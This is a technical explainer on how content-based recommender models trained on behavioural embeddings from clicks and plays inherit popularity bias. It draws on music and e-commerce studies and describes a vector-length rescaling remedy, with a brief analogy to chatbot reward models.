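# What content models inherit when they are trained on embeddings of human behaviour

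## How behaviour becomes a training target for a content model

Recommender systems are programs that choose which products, songs, films or posts to show a person. Most of them learn from records of behaviour such as clicks, plays, likes and ratings. A common technique compresses these records into a list of numbers for each item. Engineers then often train a second model to predict those numbers from the item's content alone, such as the audio of a song or the text of a product page. Chatbot developers do something similar when they train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The second model can then rank things that nobody has reacted to yet, by a standard that comes from people's past choices. Those choices reflect more than taste. People click on what a website puts at the top of the page, and a click is weak evidence that they were glad of it afterwards. The second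 model picks up some of these distortions, and may amplify them, while others are lost in training.

### From clicks to vectors

An online shop's click record is a table with one row per customer and one column per product. Each cell holds a 1 if the customer clicked on the product and a 0 otherwise. Nearly all the cells in such tables are 0. *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2025) uses Amazon electronics data covering 192,403 customers and 63,001 products, in which only 0.014% of the cells are nonzero.

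Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will choose from the choices of people with similar records. If customers who clicked on the same tripod and camera bag as Ana also tended to click on a certain lens, the lens is a good guess for Ana, even if the program has no description of it. The usual method gives every customer and every product a short vector and adjusts the numbers until the dot product of the two (the sum of the products of matching entries) is high where there was a click and low elsewhere. If Ana's vector is (0.9, 0.1) and the tripod's is (1.0, 0.0), the score is 0.9. A cookbook at (0.1, 0.8) gets 0.17. Real vectors are longer. *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (Tamm, Meehan et al., 2026) uses 128 numbers for one music dataset and 512 for another.

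The product's vector is a behavioural embedding, meaning a vector for an item or user that an algorithm computes from what people did and not from the item's content. (Wei, Nie and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Cold-Start Recommendation*, call it a collaborative embedding.)

This method fails for a camera that went on sale this morning, because its column holds only zeros and there is nothing to compute a vector from. Such a product is called a cold item, while one with a click record is a warm item. The problem is pressing for any business whose catalogue keeps changing. For example, the streaming service Tubi needs a vector for a new title at once, because its system finds titles to recommend by comparing vectors.

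The remedy is a content model, which receives only the item itself, such as its audio, text or image. The shop trains it on the warm products, which have both a description and a behavioural vector, and then runs it on the cold ones. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (Truong, Trenkle and colleagues, 2026) reports that new titles won promotion 13% faster and total viewing time rose by 0.10% when Tubi replaced vectors that reflected only a title's meaning with vectors from a content model trained on viewing behaviour.

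Distillation is training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs or internal vectors of another (the teacher). *Sparse Contrastive Learning for Content-Based Cold Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2026) describes the set-up above in these terms, with the collaborative filtering model as the teacher and the content model as the student. It is an odd sort of distillation because the two models have different inputs. The teacher's vectors come from clicks, and the student has to predict them from a product page.

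A reward model applies the same idea, but it takes in a question and a chatbot's answer and returns a single score instead of a vector. Developers train it on human preferences or reactions, such as which of two answers a rater chose. Every new answer is a cold item. The developers then train a policy, the model that produces the responses, to get high scores from the reward model. Unlike the shop's model, most reward models learn directly from the judgements, with no behavioural embedding in between. A reward model also usually has one score for everybody, whereas Ana has her own vector, so it can't reflect differences in what raters want.

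### What the best student outputs

Write x for an item's description, y for the vector that collaborative filtering gave it, and f(x) for the student's output. Training under squared error looks for the f that makes the average of ‖y − f(x)‖² as small as possible. Now let m(x) = E[y given x], the average target among all items with description x. The error splits in two:

E‖y − f(x)‖² = E‖y − m(x)‖² + E‖m(x) − f(x)‖²

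The cross term vanishes because, among items with the same description, the targets' deviations from their average sum to zero. The term E‖y − m(x)‖² does not involve f, so training cannot reduce it. The other term is zero exactly when f(x) = m(x), so the best possible student outputs the average target among items with the same description.

Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, give the general result for single numbers. The conditional mean minimises squared error and every other loss in a family called the Bregman divergences, and under mild conditions no loss outside the family has this property. The family includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the result also applies to reward models. If seven raters in ten prefer the longer of two answers, the best prediction is 0.7. Developers usually turn the gap between two scores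 into a probability with the logistic function, so the longer answer should score higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and this gap would be larger if fewer raters had disagreed.

If the target y is the sum of a part the shop wants, t, and a bias it does not want, b, then E[y given x] = E[t given x] + E[b given x], and the loss does not distinguish the two terms. Suppose the shop's front page features products with studio photographs more often, and those products collect extra clicks. A student that receives the photograph will reproduce the advantage, because the photograph predicts it. If the shop instead chooses front-page products by lottery, the chosen products also collect extra clicks, but their descriptions do not predict which ones were chosen, so the student spreads the extra clicks evenly over the whole catalogue. Real merit can be lost in the same way. If customers love a lens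 for a reason its description never mentions, the student will give it the vector of an ordinary lens.

Behavioural data can contain strong patterns that nobody planned. In an early study of films, *The Deep Journey from Content to Collaborative Filtering*, Barkan, Koenigstein and Yogev (2016) trained student models under squared error to predict films' behavioural vectors from different pieces of information. Release year alone gave a lower error than the plot summary (19.8 against 20.3 on their scale), and also did better than genre, actors or director. They suggest that studios promote films heavily around their release, so people watch films of similar date together. On this explanation, advertising schedules had become a leading feature of the target, which a model could recover from the release year alone.

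In a dot product, a longer item vector raises the score for every customer whose vector points even partly in the same direction, and popular items tend to have longer vectors. Suppose four cameras have identical descriptions and vectors pointing in the same direction, but one is a best-seller with length 4 and the other three have length 1. The student receives the same input for all four, so it gives each the average length, (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75. The total is still 7, but the best-seller has lost more than half its length and the other three have each gained 75%, so the vectors now understate the best-seller's popularity and overstate that of the others. For a customer with a vector of length 1 in that direction, each camera's score equals its length. A pair of binoculars scoring 1.5 would rank below the best-seller and above the other three with the original vectors, but below all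 four with the student's.

In practice the shop would keep the click-based vectors for these warm cameras and use the student's output for a new, fifth camera with the same description. The new camera's vector would also have length 1.75, although three of the four click-based vectors have length 1.

The music data of Tamm and colleagues are skewed in the same way. Among new tracks by artists the listener had never played, 20 accounted for a fifth of the listening, and every method Tamm and colleagues tried recommended less popular tracks too often and hits too rarely. With more information about each track, a model averages over smaller groups of similar-looking tracks, so it loses less of the difference between them. When they added the average behavioural vector of the artist's other tracks to the input, accuracy often doubled or tripled. But that vector summarises behaviour, so the resulting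 model is no longer strictly a content model.

Many real systems use other losses, which do not produce the exact average. Absolute error would give all four cameras length 1, the median, and so lose the best-seller's popularity. Truong and colleagues score a viewer and a title by cosine similarity, which ignores length, and train the model to pick out the title the viewer went on to watch. Popularity can still affect the model, because popular titles supply more of the training examples. Wei and colleagues use a contrastive loss, which trains the student's vector for an item to match that item's behavioural vector better than it matches other items' vectors. Other designs copy the teacher's rankings instead of its vectors. ALDI, a method described in the survey *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), distils the distribution of ratings as well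 as the ranking.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCold*, object to direct regression. They argue that behavioural and content vectors occupy differently shaped regions of space, and that a rigid mapping between the two improves results for cold items but worsens them for warm ones. They instead use a diffusion model, which builds the vector step by step from a noisy starting point, guided by the content. But the starting point is the average vector of the most similar warm items, so the method still uses averaging, at a different stage. Whatever the loss, a model cannot tell from the description alone which of two identically described products will sell.

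### Four places where a bias can enter

A bias in the final ranking may come from the behavioural record, the method that built the embedding, the student, or how people use the student's output. The remedy depends on which of these caused the bias.

Behaviour data depend on what each customer saw. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) stresses that these data are observational. Customers click only on what the shop shows them, so a missing click may mean that they disliked the product or that it never appeared. Ratings are also selective. In a survey the paper cites, people rated both randomly chosen items and items of their own choice, and they mostly chose to rate things they liked or things that were especially good or bad. A click is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for satisfaction with a purchase. To try to make such signals more accurate, Tubi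 discards very short views, and Tamm and colleagues dropped plays that covered less than 20% of a track. Some skew is not a distortion, such as the uneven popularity one would expect in most shops. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) calls the uneven popularity already in the data "natural bias" and treats its reinforcement by the recommender as the serious problem.

The embedding method can add distortions of its own. Two shops with the same clicks will get different vectors if only one uses weighted matrix factorisation, which gives more weight to repeated behaviour than to a single click. Barkan and colleagues kept only ratings above 3.5 stars, so a film that many people hated and a film that few people saw could look alike. Popularity bias in the strict sense, recommending popular items even more often than their popularity warrants, is not in the record but arises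 when a model fits an unbalanced record.

The student's input features and starting weights both affect what it inherits. Tubi's "content" features include box-office figures and vote counts from outside sources, which are themselves records of behaviour. Most students start with a text or image encoder that someone else trained on other data, and some designs include the encoder's output directly in the student's. In *Bridging the Topological Divide* (2026), the student's vector is a multiple of the original text vector plus a learned correction, so it keeps the encoder's associations with a product alongside what it learned from clicks.

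*Keeping the Index Open* (2026) held out 742 of 3,706 items as cold and measured recall, the share of the items a user chose that appear in the top 20. Matching each candidate to the user's last item, using text vectors with no training on behaviour, gave a recall of 0.058. The trained content model reached 0.172. Switching to a newer text encoder that scores better on standard tests then cut recall by 19%. *Keeping the Index Open* did not re-tune the training for the new encoder, so the drop doesn't show that the encoder is worse, but it does show that the same clicks and training recipe can produce a different content model when the encoder changes.

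Ranking turns small differences in a model's output into large ones. If the page has one slot left, a camera scoring 1.75 gets it and a camera scoring 1.74 isn't shown. The customers' next clicks then go into the next record, creating a feedback loop that Chen and colleagues say intensifies biases over time. Optimising a policy against a score goes further than ranking, because the policy can produce new text, whereas a shop can only choose among cameras that exist. If a reward model scores longer answers very slightly higher, training can push the policy towards longer and longer answers, and the finished chatbot may have a much stronger bias towards length than the reward model or the ratings did.

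### When a trait counts as inherited

Suppose the shop's student model ranks expensive cameras first. The clicks may have favoured them, or the text encoder may have learned from web pages that praise expensive cameras, in which case the student would have ranked them highly under any teacher. Examining the student alone cannot show which explanation is right. Finding the same preference in the teacher is not enough either, because two models can develop it separately.

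A trait counts as inherited here only if the student has it because of its teacher, as shown by comparison with a similar student trained without that teacher. Ideally, the two students share their design, starting weights and product descriptions, and differ only in the teacher. Published comparisons are seldom this well controlled. On most of the datasets in Meehan and Pauwels's 2026 experiments, a content model that learned directly from the interactions, with no collaborative teacher, spread its recommendations far more evenly over the catalogue than students of such a teacher did. Its architecture and loss also differed, so the teacher may not account for the whole gap. Both kinds of student drew on the same interactions, so the comparison is evidence about the embedding method, but provides little evidence about the effect of the interaction record itself.

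A trait is "amplified" when it is stronger in the student than in its teacher or in the behavioural record. The algebra above shows that averaging can only shrink the spread of the targets, so a wider spread in the conditional average cannot explain why a student's recommendations are more lopsided than its teacher's. The cause must be another loss function, imperfect training, a different mix of items, or the winner-takes-all effect of ranking.

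Finally, a model's "values" are what it scores or ranks as better, whether or not anyone intended it to. If the shop's student ranks products with studio photographs above the rest, studio photographs are among its values. The word does not imply that the model wants anything.

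## Predicting listening habits from the sound of a song

A song is a cold item on the day of its release. Van den Oord, Dieleman and Schrauwen (2013), in *Deep content-based music recommendation*, trained a neural network to predict a song's behavioural vector from its sound. Tamm and colleagues credit them with pioneering the approach in music, and mention that the streaming service Deezer uses a method derived from it for new albums. The 2013 scores are long out of date, but the method is simple enough to show which parts of a listening record the content model inherits.

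### From play counts to song vectors

Van den Oord and colleagues started from a public dataset that contained play counts but no ratings, covering 1 million users and over 380,000 songs. They turned the counts into vectors using weighted matrix factorisation, a method Hu, Koren and Volinsky had developed for television viewing in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008).

Let r be the number of times a user played a song. The method turns r into two numbers. The preference p records only whether the user ever played the song:

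p = 1 if r > 0, and p = 0 otherwise

The confidence c sets how much that entry counts:

c = 1 + α log(1 + r/ε)

The engineer tunes the constants α and ε. With α = 2 and ε = 1 (picked for easy arithmetic), a song Ana has never played gets a confidence of 1, a song she played once gets 2.4, and a song she played ten times gets 5.8.

The algorithm then looks for a vector x for each user and a vector y for each song that together minimise

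Σ c (p − x·y)² + λ (Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖y‖²)

The first sum runs over every pair of user and song, including pairs with no plays. The λ term keeps the vectors short so that the model doesn't fit noise. Suppose the score x·y is 0.5 for all three of Ana's songs. Each score is off by 0.5, but the penalty is 0.25 for the unplayed song, 0.6 for the song she played once and 1.45 for her favourite. Errors on unplayed songs are penalised least, which is sensible because Ana may never have heard of them.

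Extra plays never raise the target above 1; they only increase the penalty for a wrong prediction. Hu and colleagues tested this design on viewing records from about 300,000 set-top boxes. They measured how far down the ranked list they found the programmes people went on to watch, where 0% is the top and a random list gives 50%. Fitting the raw counts gave 13.4%, fitting only whether a programme was watched, without confidence weights, gave 10.5%, and the full method gave 8.6%.

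For the music data, the first sum has about 382 billion terms. The algorithm holds the song vectors fixed, which gives an exact formula for each user's best vector, then holds the user vectors fixed and solves for the songs. Every unplayed song has a confidence of 1, so the program can compute their joint contribution once and correct it only for the songs each user played.

Those zeros help explain why popular items tend to have longer vectors. An obscure song has a target of 0 for nearly everyone, which a short vector fits well, while a hit needs a longer one. Dieleman (2014) also notes the link between popularity and vector length in *Recommending music on Spotify with deep learning*, an account of his follow-up work as an intern at Spotify.

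### What the song vectors hold

Van den Oord and colleagues computed factors (the individual numbers in a vector) from a small sample of the data and listed the artists at the two ends of three of them. One factor has Justin Bieber, Alicia Keys and Maroon 5 at one end and The Kills, Interpol and Beirut at the other. Another runs from Bonobo and Flying Lotus to Nickelback and Avenged Sevenfold. The third runs from Phoenix, Crystal Castles and Muse to Cat Stevens, Creedence Clearwater Revival and The Police. They interpret these as differences of style, such as electronic music versus classic rock, which seems right but is probably incomplete. The third factor also separates newer acts from those of the 1960s to 1980s, and the first separates chart pop from indie bands with smaller audiences. Nothing about computing a vector from plays keeps style separate from the age or habits of the listeners.

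They also measured how much information about style the vectors contain. For 9,330 songs, they trained a simple classifier to predict the 50 most common tags on the music site Last.fm, which cover things like genre, instruments, mood and year. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a song with the tag ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.867 with the listening vectors and 0.694 with audio features. Knowing who listens to a song was therefore a better guide to its genre and mood than these audio features were.

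The audio features in that comparison were weak, though. They were a "bag of words", which counts how often each of 4,000 typical snippets of sound occurs and ignores their order. The paper's own neural network later beat such features by a wide margin at predicting listening, but the paper did not test it on the tags. The 0.867 is good evidence that behavioural vectors contain a lot of information about style, but the gap between it and 0.694 is weak evidence about what audio lacks.

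### What the audio model recovers

The network's input is a mel-spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis and pitch, on a scale close to human hearing, on the other. Training used random three-second pieces of 29-second clips. Two convolutional layers scan the picture for short patterns, and two further layers combine those patterns into a predicted vector. To predict a vector for a whole clip, the program averages the predictions for successive pieces. The main version minimised the squared distance between the predicted vector and the song's listening vector.

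For the full test, van den Oord and colleagues used 382,410 songs and 1 million users, and held out 46,728 songs. They ranked the held-out songs for each user by the dot product of the user's vector and the song's predicted vector.

| Source of the test songs' vectors | mAP | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 0.00015 | 0.499 |
| Linear regression on the bag of words | 0.00101 | 0.645 |
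| Neural network on spectrograms | 0.00672 | 0.772 |
| Actual listening | 0.23278 | 0.961 |

AUC here is the chance that a song the user played ranks above one they didn't. Mean average precision (mAP) depends much more on the top of the list, and is calculated here over the first 500 recommendations per user. The network recovers about 59% of the above-chance AUC that real listening vectors achieve, but only 3% of their mAP. It seems to narrow the catalogue to the right area for a listener but do poorly at picking out the songs they actually play.

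Some of that gap may come from how the test was set up. The paper describes holding out songs but not individual plays, so the listening vectors in the bottom row were apparently fitted to the same plays they were then used to predict. Van den Oord and colleagues call that row an upper bound, and a model of new songs should not be expected to reach it.

Van den Oord and colleagues attribute the gap to things that audio does not contain, naming the artist's popularity, reputation and location. The paper's examples suggest that the artist's identity is another. For each of four songs, the paper lists the five nearest neighbours under vectors learned from listening data and under vectors predicted from audio. Of the 20 neighbours under the listening vectors, 15 are by the same artist as the original song, compared with only 3 under the predicted vectors. For a Daft Punk track, all five neighbours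 under the listening vectors are also by Daft Punk, while those under the predicted vectors are by Boys Noize (twice), Flying Lotus, LCD Soundsystem and Justice. Four hand-picked songs prove little, but the pattern makes sense. People play several songs by an artist they like, so those songs end up close together in the listening vectors even if they sound different, and the network isn't given the artist's name. The researchers welcomed the extra variety in the predicted neighbours.

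Audio carries some information about location, so "cannot be read from audio" was too strong. At Spotify, Dieleman trained a larger network of seven or eight layers and checked which songs activated its filters most strongly. One filter picked out Chinese pop, another Turkish pop, another rap in Spanish, and another Dutch and German carnival music. He suspected that the Chinese filter might be responding to the sounds of the language. Where audiences divide by country or language, an audio model can therefore inherit some of the division. Content also carries some information about popularity, since later content models can predict it, though often badly.

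### A loss that counts listeners

Van den Oord and colleagues also trained the same network with a second loss, which puts the predicted vector y′ back into the factorisation's weighted sum, Σ c (p − x·y′)², instead of comparing it with the song's listening vector. This loss did worse than plain squared error, even though it trains the network on the same objective that produced the listening vectors. On a subset of the 9,330 most popular songs and 20,000 users, mAP was 0.043 against 0.050 for plain squared error, and AUC was 0.701 against 0.710.

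Their explanation is that the weights make a song matter in proportion to its popularity, so the network learns popular training songs very well at the expense of the rest. A little algebra supports the mechanism. For a single song, the second loss equals

constant + (y′ − ŷ)ᵀ A (y′ − ŷ), with A = Σ c x xᵀ

where the sum in A runs over all users, and ŷ is the vector that fits the song's plays best (almost the song's listening vector, if λ is small). Both losses therefore aim at nearly the same target and differ in what they charge for missing it. Every user adds to A, but those who played the song add more because their confidence is higher. The same error thus costs more on a hit than on an obscure song by an otherwise similar artist. When two songs sound alike and have different vectors, the network's best compromise leans towards the one with more listeners.

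But A also penalises errors in some directions of the vector space more heavily than in others, and this could have hurt accuracy even if popularity played no part. Van den Oord and colleagues qualified their explanation with "presumably" and did not break the results down by popularity. They also didn't try the second loss on the full catalogue, where popularity varies far more. The comparison does show that two students with the same architecture, songs and listening vectors can differ because of the loss alone.

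Popularity still influences a model trained with plain squared error, because the target vectors differ in length. At Spotify, Dieleman rescaled every target vector to length 1 before training to reduce this influence. His training songs still came from the million most popular tracks on the service. He hoped the system would help lesser-known bands, but had not yet tested it on listeners.

### Whether playing a song means liking it

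The factorisation sets p to 1 after a single play, which van den Oord and colleagues explicitly take to mean that the user enjoys the song. The confidence weight softens this assumption but never reverses it, because no entry in the data can record dislike. If Ana plays a song once and hates it, the model is still trained to give it a score of 1, only with less weight than for her favourites.

Hu and colleagues faced this problem with television data, since a programme may play while the viewer is asleep. They halved the weight of the third programme after a channel change and cut the weight of the fifth almost to zero. Play counts alone don't allow this correction because they don't record what was playing before each song.

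Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, tested the related idea that more plays mean more interest. Using about 11 million interactions on Deezer, they estimated how likely a user is to listen to a song for at least 30 seconds, instead of skipping it, after a given number of earlier plays. The probability rises until about ten plays and then falls as people tire of the song, while the confidence weight keeps rising. When they replaced that weight with weights based on these listening probabilities, the share of users' later choices that appeared in the top ten rose slightly, from 2.39% to 2.47%. Someone who is sick of a song after fifty plays presumably did enjoy it at some point, so the usual weights seem to reflect past liking fairly well but are a poorer guide to what the person wants next.

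A bigger concern is that much of what people play comes from the service's recommendations. Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) released records of 4.65 billion listens from the streaming service Yandex Music in *Yambda-5B*, with a flag for whether each listen came from a recommendation. Of these listens, 48.7% did. There were only about two likes for every hundred listens, and 42% of the likes also followed a recommendation.

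Stoikov and Wen (2021), in *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders*, argue that treating played songs as liked and unheard songs as disliked favours well-known artists, who appear on more playlists. They built an app in which users hear clips they can't search for or skip, and must like or dislike each one. Users disliked 61% of the clips. They liked 50.1% of the recommendations from a model trained on likes alone, with unheard songs as the negatives, and 59.6% when real dislikes were added, a much larger gain than the one from reweighting plays. Under both kinds of training, however, recommendations of well-known artists succeeded 3.7 percentage points more often than those of lesser-known artists. The experiment gives strong support for collecting dislikes, but doesn't show that the lack of them caused the advantage for well-known artists. It also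 didn't measure how many recommendations each group of artists received.

An audio model inherits these distortions only as far as sound predicts them, as with the studio photographs on the shop's front page. For example, it could inherit one if a service fills its study playlists with quiet piano music. The Yandex flag would allow a direct test. Researchers could build one set of song vectors from recommended plays and another from plays that users chose themselves, train a copy of the same audio network on each set, and compare their recommendations.

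### Adding the artist's back catalogue

Newer audio models have not solved the problem. *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems*, a 2026 comparison of audio encoders, ranked 589 new tracks by their similarity to others, using ten kinds of audio features. The best, a neural encoder called MERT, put at least one correct track in the top 20 for 28% of users. Hand-designed features like those used to build the 2013 bag of words did so for 24%, ahead of three of the neural encoders.

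Recent work has made more progress by giving the model the artist's name again. In *Artist Considerations in Offline Evaluation of Music Recommender Systems*, Meehan and Pauwels (2025) tested the name alone, using a rule that ignores sound and recommends only songs by artists the user has already played, starting with those they have played most widely. On new songs, the rule made 12,266 correct recommendations, compared with 8,667 for the best audio-based method, but it cannot introduce users to new artists.

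ACARec, built by Tamm and colleagues, uses the artist more carefully. It compares a new track's audio with that of the artist's existing tracks, each of which has an audio vector and a behavioural vector. It averages the behavioural vectors, giving more weight to the tracks most relevant to the new one, and a learned gate controls how far the result moves from the artist's unweighted average. Training still uses the squared-error loss from 2013. During training, the system leaves each song's own vector out of its artist's catalogue, so that it has to treat the song as new.

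Tamm and colleagues also gave the artist's average vector to a version of the 2013 method, which then beat every other existing method they tried on the Yandex data. ACARec improved on its overall ranking accuracy by 10%, with a gain of 35% for artists the listener had never played and 3% for familiar artists. The two methods were almost level on the other dataset, which had far fewer new tracks to choose from. The artist's average alone, without audio, reached 94% of ACARec's score on that dataset but only 28% on the Yandex data. How much the sound contributes evidently depends on how many new songs there are to choose from.

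The kind of artist information a model gets also matters. When Meehan and Pauwels added the average sound of an artist's songs to an audio-similarity method, overall accuracy rose, but recommendations of unfamiliar artists got worse. When Tamm and colleagues added average listening vectors, accuracy improved both overall and for unfamiliar artists. This may be because listening vectors connect artists who share an audience, while average sound mostly links songs by the same artist.

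If the model also uses the artist's catalogue, a new song inherits whatever else is in the vectors of the artist's earlier songs. A new track by a star starts close to the star's earlier hits, and its vector is probably long, like theirs. If past promotion or playlist placement earned some of those hits' plays, the new track benefits from them before anyone has heard it. An audio-only model would give two identical-sounding songs the same starting vector, whoever recorded them.

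Tamm and colleagues checked whether ACARec favors popular artists. They split the artists in the Yandex data into five equal groups by number of past listeners, and counted how many in each group were successfully recommended at least once to a listener who had never played them. ACARec's rate was slightly higher for more popular artists. The less popular groups did about as well as under competing methods, and the researchers conclude that the gain in accuracy does not make results worse for less popular artists.

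That is mildly reassuring, but the measure counts one success the same as a thousand, so it could miss a large shift in total exposure towards stars. The main competing models also had the artist's average as an input, so the comparison is a poor test of the effect of adding artist information.

The experiment excluded new artists, who have the most to lose. ACARec needs earlier songs by the same artist, so the test covers only artists who already had songs in the training data. Newcomers accounted for 15% of the listening to new tracks in the Yandex data and 6.5% in the other dataset. Tamm and colleagues suggest using a track-only method for them, but did not test how a debut single scored that way would rank against a new song by an established artist in the same list.

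## New products judged popular because of their descriptions

Van den Oord and colleagues listed popularity among the things that audio does not contain. A content model still has to give every new item a vector, and the vector's length pushes the item up or down in most people's rankings. That length therefore acts as an estimate of popularity, whether or not there are good grounds for one. In a 2025 paper, Meehan and Pauwels examined how these estimates affect new items. Their study is probably the most direct test so far of whether a content model inherits popularity bias from a behavioural embedding.

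### Three students of one teacher

The experiment used two Amazon datasets, Clothing and Electronics, and Microlens, a collection of 17,228 short videos with 98,129 users. In each dataset, Meehan and Pauwels picked a fifth of the items at random, hid their interactions from every model and treated those items as cold. The content was text for Clothing, text and images for Electronics, and text, images and video for Microlens.

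Meehan and Pauwels fitted a recommender called FREEDOM, the teacher, to the warm items. Three student models learned from it how to turn content into item vectors. During training, Heater randomly uses either an item's behavioural vector or a vector computed from its content. GAR uses adversarial training, in which a generator learns to produce vectors that are hard to distinguish from the teacher's. GoRec is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the teacher's vectors with the content as a guide. Meehan and Pauwels tuned all three for accuracy alone, as engineers usually do. They also included a simple baseline with no teacher, which recommends new items whose content resembles that of items a customer has already chosen.

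They measured accuracy for customers with NDCG@20. It gives credit for each item in a customer's top 20 that the customer chose, with more credit near the top of the list, and divides the total by the best possible score. Using the same lists, they also measured how high each item ranks for the people who chose it, a measure taken from *Fairness among New Items in Cold Start Recommender Systems* by Zhu, Kim and colleagues. Gini-diversity measures how evenly the places in the top 20 are spread over the items, regardless of accuracy. It is 1 if every item appears equally often and close to 0 if a few items take nearly all the places.

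### Fifty products with a quarter of the places

Electronics had 12,601 cold products. The 50 that GoRec recommended most filled 27.6% of all top-20 places, about 70 times an equal share, so the average customer's list would contain five or six of them. Another 1,326 products, more than a tenth of the total, appeared in no customer's top 20.

To find out what the favoured products had in common, Meehan and Pauwels took the most recommended tenth of the cold products and, for each, found the ten warm products with the most similar content. Those ten often included a very popular product, typically one in the top 1%. Ten warm products picked at random would include one from the top 1% only about a tenth of the time. So if a phone charger sells extremely well, a new charger with a similar photograph and description may start near the top of thousands of recommendation lists.

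The guess was often wrong. Some products with only a handful of interested customers received tens of thousands of top-20 places, while popular products often received few. "Interested" here means that the customer reviewed or otherwise interacted with the product on Amazon, so a product that Amazon rarely displayed would also look unpopular. But the students' task was to predict those same interactions, and they did it badly.

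FREEDOM also recommended a small set of warm products far more often than their popularity justified. Those products were popular, so recommending them to everybody still produced a fair number of hits. The new products that a student recommends too often may resemble popular products only in their descriptions.

### How popularity gets into the length of a vector

A product with a long vector can score higher than a better match, because the score is a dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between two vectors multiplied by their lengths. Suppose a customer's vector has length 1. A product whose vector has length 5 and a cosine of 0.3 with the customer's vector scores 1.5. A product whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores only 0.9, although it fits the customer's taste much better.

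In many recommenders, more popular items tend to have longer vectors. Kim, Park and Kim (2023), in *Test-Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation*, trained a standard model on three datasets with two losses and found correlations between length and popularity of 0.47 to 0.84. Meehan and Pauwels cite theoretical work that explains that popular items are sampled more often in training, so their vectors grow faster.

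Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, traced the link between vector length and popularity to weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every vector slightly at each step to prevent overfitting. Only the items in the current batch of examples also get an update from the ranking loss, and popular items are in more batches. Length correlated strongly with popularity under moderate weight decay, even when the loss depended only on angles, but weakly when there was no weight decay. Stronger decay also improved accuracy on popular items and reduced it on unpopular ones. Part of the bias that reaches the student therefore comes from how engineers set weight decay.

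The student then learns which content goes with long vectors. Meehan and Pauwels plotted the length of each cold product's vector against the number of lists the product appeared in, and found that products with longer vectors appeared more often.

An ideal student trained on squared error gives each new product the average vector length of the products it resembles, but recommendation lists can still be very uneven. If the average length is 3 among products that resemble best-sellers and 1 among the rest, every new product that resembles a best-seller gets a length of 3. It then ranks above most other new products for any customer whose vector points even roughly in its direction. Content may be a poor guide to popularity, but the ranking does not account for how uncertain the predicted length is.

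### Pulling the lengths together

Meehan and Pauwels's remedy changes the vectors after training. It moves each length towards the average and leaves the direction alone:

new length = μ + (old length − μ)/(1 + α)

Here μ is the average length of the student's vectors for warm items, and α sets how strongly lengths are pulled toward that average. Setting α = 1 halves each item's distance from μ. If μ = 2, an item of length 5 moves to 3.5, so the program multiplies its vector by 0.7, and an item of length 1 moves to 1.5. The two products from the earlier example now score 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.05 and 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so the one that suits the customer comes first. As α grows, all lengths approach μ and the ranking comes to depend only on angles.

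Kim and colleagues had already used a similar correction for warm items, dividing each item's vector by its length or a power of its length. The formula is attractive for new items because it needs no retraining and no popularity figures, which new items do not have yet.

On Electronics, the share of places going to GoRec's top 50 products fell from 27.6% to 13.6%, and the number of products that appeared in nobody's list fell from 1,326 to 6. All three students became much more even, at some cost in accuracy:

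| Electronics, top 20 | NDCG before | NDCG after | Gini-diversity before | Gini-diversity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heater | 0.0144 | 0.0132 | 0.136 | 0.482 |
| GAR | 0.0150 | 0.0131 | 0.246 | 0.503 |
| GoRec | 0.0175 | 0.0166 | 0.150 | 0.325 |
| Content similarity, no teacher | 0.0188 | – | 0.431 | – |

On Electronics, NDCG@20 fell by between 5% (GoRec) and 13% (GAR). On Clothing and Microlens, it stayed level or rose slightly, while Gini-diversity rose by between a third and three quarters. Meehan and Pauwels explain that cutting back the products a warm recommender recommends most removes many correct recommendations, whereas the products a student model recommends most are so often wrong that removing them makes room for better ones. This fits the results on Clothing and Microlens well, but the losses on Electronics suggest that embedding lengths there did contain some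 real information about which products would sell.

Gini-diversity can make the remedy look better than it is, because a program that recommended products at random would score close to 1. Item-side accuracy is a useful check. GoRec's average on Electronics rose from 0.0092 to 0.0110, so some products did reach more of the customers who wanted them. Nearly every product now appears in somebody's list, but the worst-served 80% still seldom reach a customer who wants them, and their score rose only from 0.0000 to 0.0004. In a 2026 follow-up, Meehan and Pauwels found that at least 60% of the cold Electronics products still had no successful recommendation under any method they plotted, including the rescaled GoRec.

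On Electronics, the simple baseline had a higher NDCG@20 than all three students and was more even than any of them were before rescaling. With lists of 50 products, GoRec overtook it (0.0241 against 0.0215), but Heater and GAR did not. The baseline seems good at putting a few relevant products at the very top, while GoRec finds more of them further down. For a page with 20 slots, a shop with this catalogue would have gained little from the behavioural embedding to offset the bias.

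Popularity can also affect the direction of an item's vector, not only its length. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) reports that item vectors spread along one main axis from unpopular to popular items. Rescaling leaves directions unchanged, so it would not remove this pattern. Kim and colleagues saw something similar with one of their two losses: popular items had high cosines even with users who did not want them. With the other loss, the cosine mostly separated wanted from unwanted items regardless of popularity. How much of the popularity signal rescaling removes may therefore depend on how the engineers trained the teacher.

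### Whether the students are worse than the teacher

Meehan and Pauwels write that the students are "affected more severely" than the warm model. This could mean two things, and the evidence for them differs.

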